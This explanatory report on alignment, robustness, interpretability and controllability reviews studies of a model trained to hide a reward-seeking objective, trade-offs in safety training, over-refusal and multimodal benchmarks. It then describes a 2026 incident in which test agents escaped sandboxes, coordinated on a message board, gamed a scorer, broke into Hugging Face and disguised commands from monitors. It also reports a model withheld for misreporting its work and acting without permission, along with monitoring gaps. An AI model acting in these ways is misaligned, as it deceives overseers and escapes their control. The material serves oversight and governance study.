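Interpretability matters most for alignment when a model behaves well in tests for the wrong reason. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) created this situation in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to do whatever it had learned that reward models score highly, including things no user had asked for. Its training documents described invented quirks of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. The model also learned not to reveal this aim when asked.

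Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. The three that had its weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send it prompts, failed. The successful teams used several methods, including sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and unusual prompts.

The comparison shows the value of access, but not how much of the success came from looking inside the model, because the same three teams also had the data. Searching the data works especially well when someone has written documents about the flaw. An objective that arose from millions of ordinary reward scores might leave no such documents. The teams also had reason to expect that something was wrong, which gave them a better chance than an auditor who must decide whether a flaw exists.

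### Control outside the tested settings

A control method can fail under distribution shift, just as a classifier can. A guarantee from *GenCtrl*, for instance, covers only the kinds of request and starting text that the tester sampled. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) examined this problem for activation steering in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. A vector's effect varied widely between inputs, and for some concepts it had the opposite of the intended effect on many inputs. Vectors often still worked when prompts changed, but several were brittle.

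An average can hide such failures. Suppose, with invented figures, that a language school uses steering to keep its assistant's answers simple, and the method works for 95% of typed questions but only 50% of questions sent as photos of homework. If one question in ten is a photo, the overall success rate is 90.5%. The school would have to test photos separately to learn that control fails for half of them.

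Here the method of control lacks robustness, but the two requirements don't conflict. A real conflict could arise if developers protect a model from attackers by training it to ignore instructions inside pictures, and it then also ignores a pupil's handwritten request for a simpler explanation. Better training examples could often teach the model the difference, but sometimes nothing in the input shows who wrote the words.

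### Five properties after preference training

The studies that measure several properties of the same model mostly test text-only models and cover parts of alignment along with fairness and privacy. They are still the best evidence of how broadly one kind of training affects a model.

In an early example, *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024), Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju trained three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters and one Llama model with about 7 billion. They used about 100,000 examples from a public dataset of preferences for helpful and harmless answers. They first trained each model on the preferred answers (supervised fine-tuning), then trained one copy of the resulting model with DPO and another with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback. They tested the models before training and after each stage.

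| Property | Average change | Stage mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to recognise wrong actions | Fell by 31% | Both stages |
| Toxic language | No clear change | The two stages roughly cancelled out |
| Agreeing with stereotypes | Rose by 150% | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Correct answers to questions that invite false beliefs | Fell by 25% | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Revealing private details from the conversation | Rose by 12% | PPO or DPO |

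These are relative changes. For example, the share of wrong actions that the models failed to recognise fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and to 40.3% with DPO.

The result for toxic language illustrates how training data can work against its purpose. The preferred answers were less toxic than the rejected ones, but 5.7% of the preferred answers were still highly toxic. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate all the preferred answers, including the toxic ones, whereas PPO and DPO use the comparison between preferred and rejected answers, which pushes the model toward less toxic language.

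The two largest changes may have a common cause that has little to do with ethics or prejudice. In the stereotype test, the model is asked whether it agrees with a biased statement, and each "yes" counts as a failure. The ethics test uses 983 actions, all of them wrong. The model is asked whether each is against human morality, and a "no" counts as a failure. Suppose training makes a model answer "yes" to 60% of questions instead of 40%, regardless of subject. Its stereotype failures would rise by half and its ethics failures would fall by a third, though it had learned nothing about either subject. Li and colleagues suspect that a learned tendency to agree with users explains the rise in bias. The same tendency could explain part of the improvement in ethics, and including harmless actions in the test would have shown how much.

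### Defences with side effects

Training aimed at one risk can also raise others. *From Defender to Devil?* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 defended text models, covering 12 defences, with their undefended versions. Some defences fine-tuned the model toward safer or fairer answers, some edited its weights, some tried to make it forget dangerous or private material, and one added noise in training to protect individual records. The table gives the lowest and highest relative change in three risks.

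| Aim of the defence | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Email addresses leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (5 models) | Same aim | Same aim | +1.7% to +51.9% |
| Fairness (4 models) | +8.6% to +72.4% | +10.4% to +20.0% | +17.7% to +71.4% |
| Privacy (5 models) | −0.5% to +45.1% | −3.8% to +100.0% | Same aim |

All four fairness defences made the model answer more harmful requests and refuse more harmless ones. If the model had only become more or less cautious, one of these errors would have become less frequent. Both became more frequent, so the model had become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

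In three of the five models, the safety defences made direct requests for private information succeed less often, but the model completed more prompts such as "the email address of [name] is" with a real address from its training data. For one of these models, Zephyr, the model's failure rate on direct requests fell by 36.8% while leakage rose by 27.3%. A tester who used only direct requests would have recorded an improvement in privacy and missed the increase in leakage.

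The size of these effects is hard to judge because Meng and colleagues report them as relative changes. A rise of 50% could mean 10 more leaks in 1,000 attempts or 200 more. Exactly +100.0% appears four times in their results, for different models and risks, so they may have capped larger values. Their significance tests compare five runs of each model with different random seeds, and these runs vary so little that a change of 0.49% counted as significant. These tests can't show whether training the same defence again would have the same side effect.

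There is also no control for the effect of fine-tuning itself. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, so some of the harm from the fairness defences may come from further training in general. The placebo model that Ciaperoni and colleagues recommend, a copy trained the same way on unrelated data, would separate the two effects.

Meng and colleagues propose a more specific cause. Some neurons affect two risks in opposite directions, so a defence that changes the activity of such a neuron to reduce one risk would raise the other. They estimated how much each neuron's activity raised or lowered the probability of a risky output, and kept the roughly 0.1% with the largest effects for each risk. In one Mistral model, 26 neurons were on the lists for both fairness and privacy and affected the two risks in opposite directions, and 19 did the same for fairness and safety.

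Most defences shifted the activity of these neurons in the direction that matched the measured change in risk. With safety defences, the directions matched in four of five models for each of the other two risks. Chance alone would produce a match in at least four of five models about 19% of the time, so the agreement is suggestive at best. The natural test is to train a defence without changing these neurons and see whether the side effect disappears. Meng and colleagues recommend training future defences this way.

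### The same data, four training methods

Differences between training methods can be small on familiar inputs and very large on unfamiliar ones. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a 2023 instruction-following Llama model on the same mixture of ordinary and safety examples, using PPO, DPO and two newer methods, KTO and ORPO. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs of answers. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) combines imitation of good answers with a term that makes them more probable than bad ones.

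The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer to a harmful prompt, as classified by a larger language model whose safety judgments matched human ones 98.4% of the time. The prompts in the first column come from the same source as the safety training data, and those in the other columns come from two different datasets.

| Method | Same source as training | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
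|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |

ORPO and PPO differ by about one point on familiar prompts but by 50 points on DataAdvisor. Scores on familiar prompts alone don't show that one method kept its refusals under distribution shift while the other lost half of them. The starting model's figures are less informative because its training included no safety examples.

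Better refusal of harmful requests did not noticeably increase refusal of ordinary ones, whose refusal rate stayed at or below 2.2% for every method. But the test used everyday instructions rather than the borderline requests that trigger over-refusal, so it could easily have missed an increase.

DPO had a different drawback, which was that its answers were long. The length helped when it refused a harmful request and offered a safe alternative, but made its answers to ordinary questions wordy. PPO best balanced offering alternatives with being brief. A developer could probably shorten DPO's answers by changing the preference data, since Janiak and colleagues noticed that PPO did not show its usual drift toward long answers once safety examples were in the mixture.

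### Which trade-offs are necessary?

A trade-off is necessary only if no possible model does better on both properties. An experiment with one method can't establish this, because another method might improve the first property without harming the second. On a chart of safety against helpfulness, a necessary trade-off is a boundary that no method can cross. An inefficient method falls well inside that boundary, so a better method could improve both.

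By that standard, few of the conflicts above are necessary. Obeying every order and refusing harmful ones are incompatible by definition. Tsipras and colleagues proved a limit for one kind of data and one attack strength, but real pictures may not be of that kind. ORPO's weak refusals clearly come from the method, because models trained with DPO gave fewer harmful answers on all three datasets while refusing at most one percentage point more of the ordinary requests. Averaging CLIP's weights removed an apparent trade-off between ImageNet accuracy and robustness.

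The results of Meng and colleagues also suggest that whether protecting privacy harms a model's ability to recognise stereotypes depends on the method. They compared two ways of making the same Llama model forget private text. One raised its errors in recognising stereotypes by 45.4%, while the other, which trained the model to say that it didn't know, lowered them by 46.8%.

A conflict between two requirements can matter in practice even if it is avoidable. A hospital choosing among existing models can't use a better one that hasn't been built. Whether the conflict is avoidable matters more to developers and rule-makers, because it determines whether they can reasonably ask for both properties.

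### What multi-modal benchmarks cover

Several benchmarks already measure multiple aspects of trustworthiness in multimodal models. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced MultiTrust, which tests truthfulness, safety, robustness, fairness and privacy in 32 tasks. Its successor, MultiTrust-X (2025), keeps these five aspects and also tests methods meant to improve them. *MMDT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers both models that generate images and models that interpret them, and tests safety, hallucination, fairness, privacy, adversarial robustness and performance on unfamiliar inputs. *VHELM* (Lee, Tu and colleagues, 2024) tests safety, toxicity, bias, fairness and robustness alongside ordinary abilities such as perception and reasoning.

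| Benchmark | Alignment | Robustness | Interpretability | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiTrust | Safety, truthfulness, fairness | Unfamiliar and adversarial inputs | No test of its own | No test of its own |
| MMDT | Safety, hallucination, fairness | Unfamiliar and adversarial inputs | No test of its own | No test of its own |
| VHELM | Safety, toxicity, bias, fairness | Altered inputs | No test of its own | No test of its own |
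| MultiTrust-X | As MultiTrust, before and after attempted improvements | As MultiTrust | No test of its own | No test of its own |

None of the four benchmarks tests whether an explanation is faithful, or whether users can bring the output to a stated target. One practical reason is that evaluators can score alignment and robustness by sending inputs and reading answers, while a test of faithfulness also needs an intervention. But some interventions, such as recolouring a detail that the model cites, need no access to the model's internals. Evaluators could also test control by asking for the same answer at three reading levels.

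A high score on any of these benchmarks therefore leaves half of the requirements unmeasured. The benchmarks also miss the effects of later adaptation, because they test a model as it stands. MultiTrust-X comes closest to measuring how improving one requirement affects another in multi-modal models. It tested eight methods of improvement and found that few raised trustworthiness overall, while many made the model less useful in other ways.

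MultiTrust's most useful idea for joint testing is to pair text with irrelevant pictures. Attaching such a picture made models more likely to reveal private information or express bias. Separate tests of text and vision would have missed this, since the failure depends on the combination.

### Requiring several norms in one answer

A benchmark can also require each answer to pass every test. *Are Aligned Large Language Models Still Misaligned?* and *Can Large Language Models Make Everyone Happy?* (both Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues, 2026) apply this rule to safety, general human values and cultural norms, which are all parts of alignment. In one of their examples, the question is whether companies should monitor what employees do online, and the answer is that they should do so freely, regardless of privacy. A judge model passes this answer on safety and culture but fails it on values, so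 the answer counts as misaligned, although averaging the three results would have given it 67%.

Both papers compare general models with models fine-tuned for one of the three norms. They report *coverage*, C, the share of misaligned outputs that the judge flags, and the *false failure rate*, F, the share of aligned outputs that it flags. The final score is the harmonic mean of C and 1 − F.

In the first paper, general models had coverage of about 80% and false failure rates of about 18%. Safety-tuned models reached 97.6% coverage on the safety questions, but with a false failure rate of 56.1%. Naseem and colleagues conclude that tuning for one norm makes models fail when several apply. The second paper summarizes its findings as trade-offs of 12% to 34% but gives no formula for this range. The upper end matches the false failure rate on questions where values and culture both matter and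 the model must understand how people or things are related.

These numbers are hard to interpret because the labels "aligned" and "misaligned" belong to reference answers in the dataset, while the judge assesses a new answer from the tested model. Under the printed definition, a model that gave only acceptable answers would have nothing flagged, so its coverage and final score would both be zero. There are smaller problems too. The harmonic mean for the safety-tuned model above is 60.6, not the reported 63.4. Both papers also report datasets of exactly 382,424 samples, though the datasets were built from different prompts, and the first paper gives 24,499 elsewhere. The rule that one answer must satisfy every norm is sound, but the measured trade-offs need confirmation before anyone relies on them.

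### Why averages mislead

The four requirements can each have a high pass rate and still fail together quite often. Suppose a tester checks 1,000 cases and each requirement holds in 95% of them, so each fails in 50. If the same 50 cases fail every time, all four requirements hold in 950 cases, or 95%. If no two failures fall on the same case, 200 cases have a failure and all four hold in only 80%. For n requirements with pass rates p₁, …, pₙ, the share of cases in which all hold lies between

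max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) and the smallest of the pass rates.

If the failures are independent, the share is 0.95⁴, or 81%, which is close to the worst case because rare failures seldom coincide by chance.

Real failures are unlikely to be independent. An unfamiliar photograph may cause both a wrong answer and a false explanation of it, which would move the joint rate toward 95%. Conflicts between requirements lower the joint rate because the failures fall on different cases, as when a model fails on control by refusing harmless requests and fails on alignment by obeying harmful ones. Testers can't calculate the joint rate from four separate scores, so they have to test all four requirements on the same cases.

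Averaging makes this worse because a high score on one requirement can offset a low score on another. A model with pass rates of 100%, 100%, 100% and 80% also averages 95%, but it can satisfy all four requirements in at most 80% of cases. This kind of offsetting occurs in the results of Janiak and colleagues, who averaged how much each method lost on unfamiliar inputs across five properties. On one set of inputs, the average losses looked similar, at 0.138 for DPO and 0.155 for KTO. KTO's loss in safety was more than twice DPO's (0.177 against 0.077), but its much smaller loss in brevity helped offset this in the average.

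Averages across methods can be just as misleading. The two methods for making a model forget private text changed its errors about stereotypes by +45.4% and −46.8%, an average of −0.7%. A reader who saw only the average would conclude that such methods barely affect these errors, although one of them increased them considerably.

A joint test would check all four requirements on each case. For a model that reads X-rays, a case might be one scan with one question. The answer must be acceptable to a radiologist and stay acceptable when the scan comes from a different machine. If the model cites a shadow as its reason, removing the shadow must change the answer. When the user asks for a version a patient can follow, the model must write one without changing the diagnosis. The single score would be the share of cases that pass all four checks.

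Even that score depends on which scans are included, how large a change in the answer counts, and how simple the patient's version must be. Somebody has to make these choices and state them. The score also counts a slightly technical word the same as a missed tumour. A developer can set a separate limit for the most harmful failures and publish the four pass rates beside the joint one, so that buyers can see which requirement is failing and decide whether it matters for their use.

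## What do developers and regulators check before release, and after a model is changed?

Developers don't base a release on one joint score. They go through several steps, most of which examine only some of the four requirements.

| Step | What the developer decides | Requirements examined |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Whether the model refuses harmful requests, resists attacks and stays within its instructions | Alignment, robustness, sometimes controllability |
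| System card | What to publish about the tests and known faults | Only those the developer tested |
| Threshold judgement | Whether the model could do severe harm | None directly |
| Restricted access | Who may use the model, and with which tools | Controllability |
| Monitoring | Whether behaviour in use needs a response | Alignment and robustness, with help from interpretability |
| Withdrawal | Whether to stop or replace the model | Controllability |

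A *system card* is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its test results, known failures and safeguards. It has no pass mark, so a developer can report a problem and still release the model. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra, which it disclosed was harder to monitor than its predecessor. The failure rates in a card can also be too low if the model recognises tests and behaves better in them.

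Whether a model has reached a risk threshold depends on what it can do. A model that can break into computers may never do so, but its failures would cause more damage, so it needs stronger safeguards. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks. It then extended compulsory monitoring from training and evaluations to all use of Astra with tools, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

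Restricting access lets a developer learn from real use while few people depend on the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole series of actions and gave users more control. It then restored limited access.

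Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes how OpenAI monitors its models in layers. Classifiers monitor the model's activations, other models review its reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents read the full record and decide whether to alert a person. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. After a severe alert, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is false; otherwise, they should pause the activity. So up to an hour could pass before anyone stops the model. Help Net Security reports that the system adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

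A developer can withdraw a model if it runs the service, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic GPT-4o update, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

Some proposals add checks well before release. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, describe decision gates in six phases, from specification to monitoring, with stricter safeguards where a failure would be irreversible. They acknowledge they have not tested the framework empirically.

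### Safety cases

Developers can use a *safety case* to explain why their test results are enough, which a list of results alone doesn't do. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends them for decisions about developing a model as well as releasing it.

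In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases for the training of its most advanced models. By 18 November it had introduced them, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which also says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before outside release. The following outline uses measures that OpenAI has described, though the arrangement is only an illustration:

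- **Main claim:** this training run will not cause serious harm outside the research environment.
- **Containment:** the model can't reach the live internet. As evidence, teams of OpenAI's strongest models have tried to get out and failed.
- **Monitoring:** if the model does get out, staff will notice and stop it in time. The evidence is the response time in drills and past incidents.
- **Alignment:** the model is unlikely to try. The evidence comes from behavioural tests during training.

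Reviewers can ask whether each piece of evidence in the case supports its claim, and whether the claims together support the conclusion. They should also ask whether the safeguards could fail for the same reason. Suppose containment, monitoring and alignment each fail in 1% of runs. If they fail independently, all three fail in one run in a million. Now suppose one run in 1,000 uses a test setup with no monitoring and with the model's usual behavioural safeguards switched off. Only containment protects those runs, and it fails 1% of the time, which adds one disaster per 100,000 runs and makes the total risk about 11 times as high.

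In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubts that OpenAI's proposal would be enough but considers it far better than existing practice if the company carries it out fully. That condition matters because OpenAI writes the argument, gathers the evidence and wants to train the model.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The models ran as agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept them away from the internet and from one another. The agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

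Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used a shared software service as a message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

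Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the expected answers without doing the tasks. But they believed the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more weight on their search for solutions. The attack was pointless in either case, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating.

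All four requirements bear on what went wrong, though not equally.

**Alignment** failed most clearly. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task but continued anyway. One hesitated to run unauthorised code until another agent posted "GO", which it took as permission. A few refused to take part or tried to stop the transfer of private data, so the models had learned some relevant norms but did not follow them consistently. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded similar behaviour. An agent meant to recreate a hidden program broke in, copied the original and received a high reward.

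**Robustness** is a less complete explanation. OpenAI had trained its models to work together on a shared task through an official tool, and it says in its technical report that the message board took them outside their usual training distribution. But it also reports that agents improvised such channels during training from May onwards and that training reinforced the habit, so the situation was less unfamiliar than OpenAI's description suggests.

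The models' behaviour also depended heavily on the software and instructions around them. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI's usual product setup made the models more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure during the same test. The original test had removed protections that customers' versions had, whereas the usual worry is that a model will behave better in tests than in use.

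The **interpretability** evidence was available, because the agents often described their plans openly in their chains of thought. OpenAI already monitored such reasoning in many training runs, but not in these evaluations. Business Today reports that when OpenAI later replayed the records through its expanded monitoring, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach. This is weak evidence about future incidents, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from this one. A new incident in September was a fairer test. When a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

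Records of actions can also mislead a monitor. METR found at least 96 transcripts, of about 1,300, in which agents made one command appear to run while another ran. These were small, obvious trials. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer.

**Controllability** failed both in the sandbox and in the organisation. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. After an alert on 27 June, on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over the shared service, which it repaired before resuming cyber tests on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI linked its agents to the attack only on 20 July, four days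 after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and a stop control is of little use if the people who hold it don't recognise such signs.

CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security. Several protections were missing at once because the test was deliberately run without the usual safeguards, much as in the example of the rare test setup.

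The outside investigators looked mainly at 7 to 13 July. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether the safeguards worked and whether the planned repairs would be enough. They also couldn't run the main model themselves. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although agents based on that model had joined the attack. METR caught several mistakes in the model's analysis and could not rule out that the model had misled it. The evidence therefore establishes the number of participants better than their motives, and it doesn't show how often similar behaviour occurs elsewhere.

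### A release that tests stopped

On 28 September, news broke that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, its next planned model. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by thezvi, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways: it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

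Dishonesty is a failure of alignment, and a model that exceeds its permissions fails at both alignment and controllability. OpenAI tested for these faults and acted on the results. But comparing a model with the previous version catches only the decline between those two versions. Each version might be slightly less honest than the last and still pass, so the total decline could become large unless every version also had to meet a fixed minimum.

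OpenAI also lost less by this decision than it would have by abandoning the model, because it hopes to give the same base model more reinforcement learning and use it for later versions. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as a normal part of business, since users would not have liked the model.

OpenAI had separately paused training of its most capable models after the September escape. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after agents tested the new defences and OpenAI fixed the flaws they found. By then OpenAI had cut off internet access. In its November post, it said that training its most advanced models without live access was the responsible approach for now, and it still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it was holding back.

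### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for *high-risk systems*, such as software that ranks job applicants, and for *general-purpose models*, which have many uses. The table matches the Act's main technical duties with the four requirements.

| Provision | What it requires | Closest requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 (high-risk) | Instructions and enough transparency for users to interpret the output | Interpretability |
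| Article 14 (high-risk) | People who can understand, override and stop the system | Controllability |
| Article 15 (high-risk) | Suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Robustness |
| Article 53 (general-purpose) | Documentation for authorities and for companies that build on the model | Supports checks of all four |
| Article 55 (general-purpose, with systemic risk) | Evaluation, adversarial testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | Alignment and robustness |

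The articles match these properties only loosely. A company could give users good instructions under Article 13 even if nobody can explain faithfully why the model gave a particular answer. Article 14 requires that a person be able to stop the system, but not that the model produce every style or reading level a user requests. Alignment has no article of its own, though parts of it fall under the duties to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

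The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

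California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a report before they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, sets out how the company's practices fit this law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. It covers released models and, in some cases, internal models that might get around oversight. Covering internal models matters because the main model in the July incident was never meant for the public, so a check only at release would have come too late.

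The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary and carries no penalties. It organises the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. It explicitly includes explainability, so it covers interpretability more directly than Article 13 does. A company can use the framework to decide what to test, but it sets no pass marks, and a customer or regulator needs a contract or a law to require a particular result.

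### When another company changes the model

If a recruitment firm fine-tunes another developer's general-purpose model to rank job applicants and sells it to employers, the firm would normally be the *provider* of a high-risk system under the AI Act, because it has given the model a high-risk purpose. Once the rules apply, the firm must meet Articles 13 to 15. The original developer remains responsible for the general-purpose model and must supply documentation. Employers must follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system.

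A later change requires a new assessment if it is a *substantial modification*, meaning one that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If the firm had planned and assessed monthly updates within stated limits, those updates need not trigger a new assessment. Extending the system from ranking applicants to deciding whom to dismiss would probably require one.

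A separate test determines whether the firm also becomes the provider of a *general-purpose model*. Under European Commission guidelines, the main indicator is how much computing the modification uses. The firm generally becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original training, and its duties then cover only the modification.

Few fine-tuning projects come near that threshold. The computing needed to train a given model grows roughly in proportion to the number of training tokens. If the original developer used 10 trillion tokens, the firm would reach the threshold at about 3.3 trillion. Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens uses 3 million, about a millionth of the threshold. Yet 6,000 examples of insecure code were enough to make GPT-4o misbehave on unrelated questions. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with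 Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) cites a similar objection from Hacker and Holweg, that model editing and activation steering can change behaviour substantially with almost no computing.

Afdideh and colleagues propose a common vocabulary for recording such changes. It covers 48 techniques and describes each along six dimensions. If the recruitment firm used a LoRA adapter, its record might look like this:

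| Dimension | Question | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | What changes? | Weights, through an added adapter |
| Goal | Why? | To specialise the model cheaply |
| Data | What does it need? | A small labelled dataset |
| Persistence | How long does it last? | Permanent, until the next planned or unplanned update |
| Scope | How much of the model changes? | Part of it, in a removable module |
| Model type | What is the firm adapting? | A multi-modal language model |

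A regulator could use this record to see that the firm changed the model's weights rather than just a prompt, and that it can reverse the change. But the record describes the method and not its effect, so an adapter trained on fair rankings and one trained on biased rankings would have identical entries. Afdideh and colleagues say that whether a change requires a new assessment is a separate decision, which depends on the change's purpose, risk and effects.

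They also leave out controls around the model, such as output filters and human review. The July incident shows how much such controls can matter, yet none of the six entries would change if the firm switched off a filter. A useful change record would therefore also list the safeguards in place and the results of the same tests run before and after the change.

The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical devices describe planned changes in advance, but audits cited by Afdideh and colleagues found that submissions often omit technical details needed to judge the model's reliability. OpenAI commits to considering at least every six months whether to update the safety reports for its most capable models, and to revising them when further training changes a model's abilities, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

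### Who checks the developer?

In most of these steps, the developer chooses the tests, interprets the results and decides whether they are good enough. OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee the group's decisions, but both belong to the organisation that wants to release the model.

The investigation of the July incident shows how far outside review can be from full independence. OpenAI set the dates that METR and Redwood could examine and had the right to remove non-public information from their report. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. METR says its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some decisions about drafting and redactions. It stands by its conclusions and says OpenAI removed nothing important to them, except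 where the report notes otherwise. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called the terms extremely restrictive and argued that the law should require independent investigations of sufficiently severe incidents.

METR has proposed that companies log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

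Auditors and embedded evaluators could make developers less dependent on their own judgement. An auditor checks a company's evidence against a standard. This makes companies easier to compare, but it works only if the standard covers the right risks. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. If the companies control it, critics could still object that developers are largely judging themselves.

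An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can examine unreleased models and the systems around them. In October, METR and Redwood reported on a pilot review they had done of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times, they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. A reader of a system card could not have discovered this weakness. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Outside evaluators need continuing access to verify fixes, and the right to publish what they find if a problem remains.
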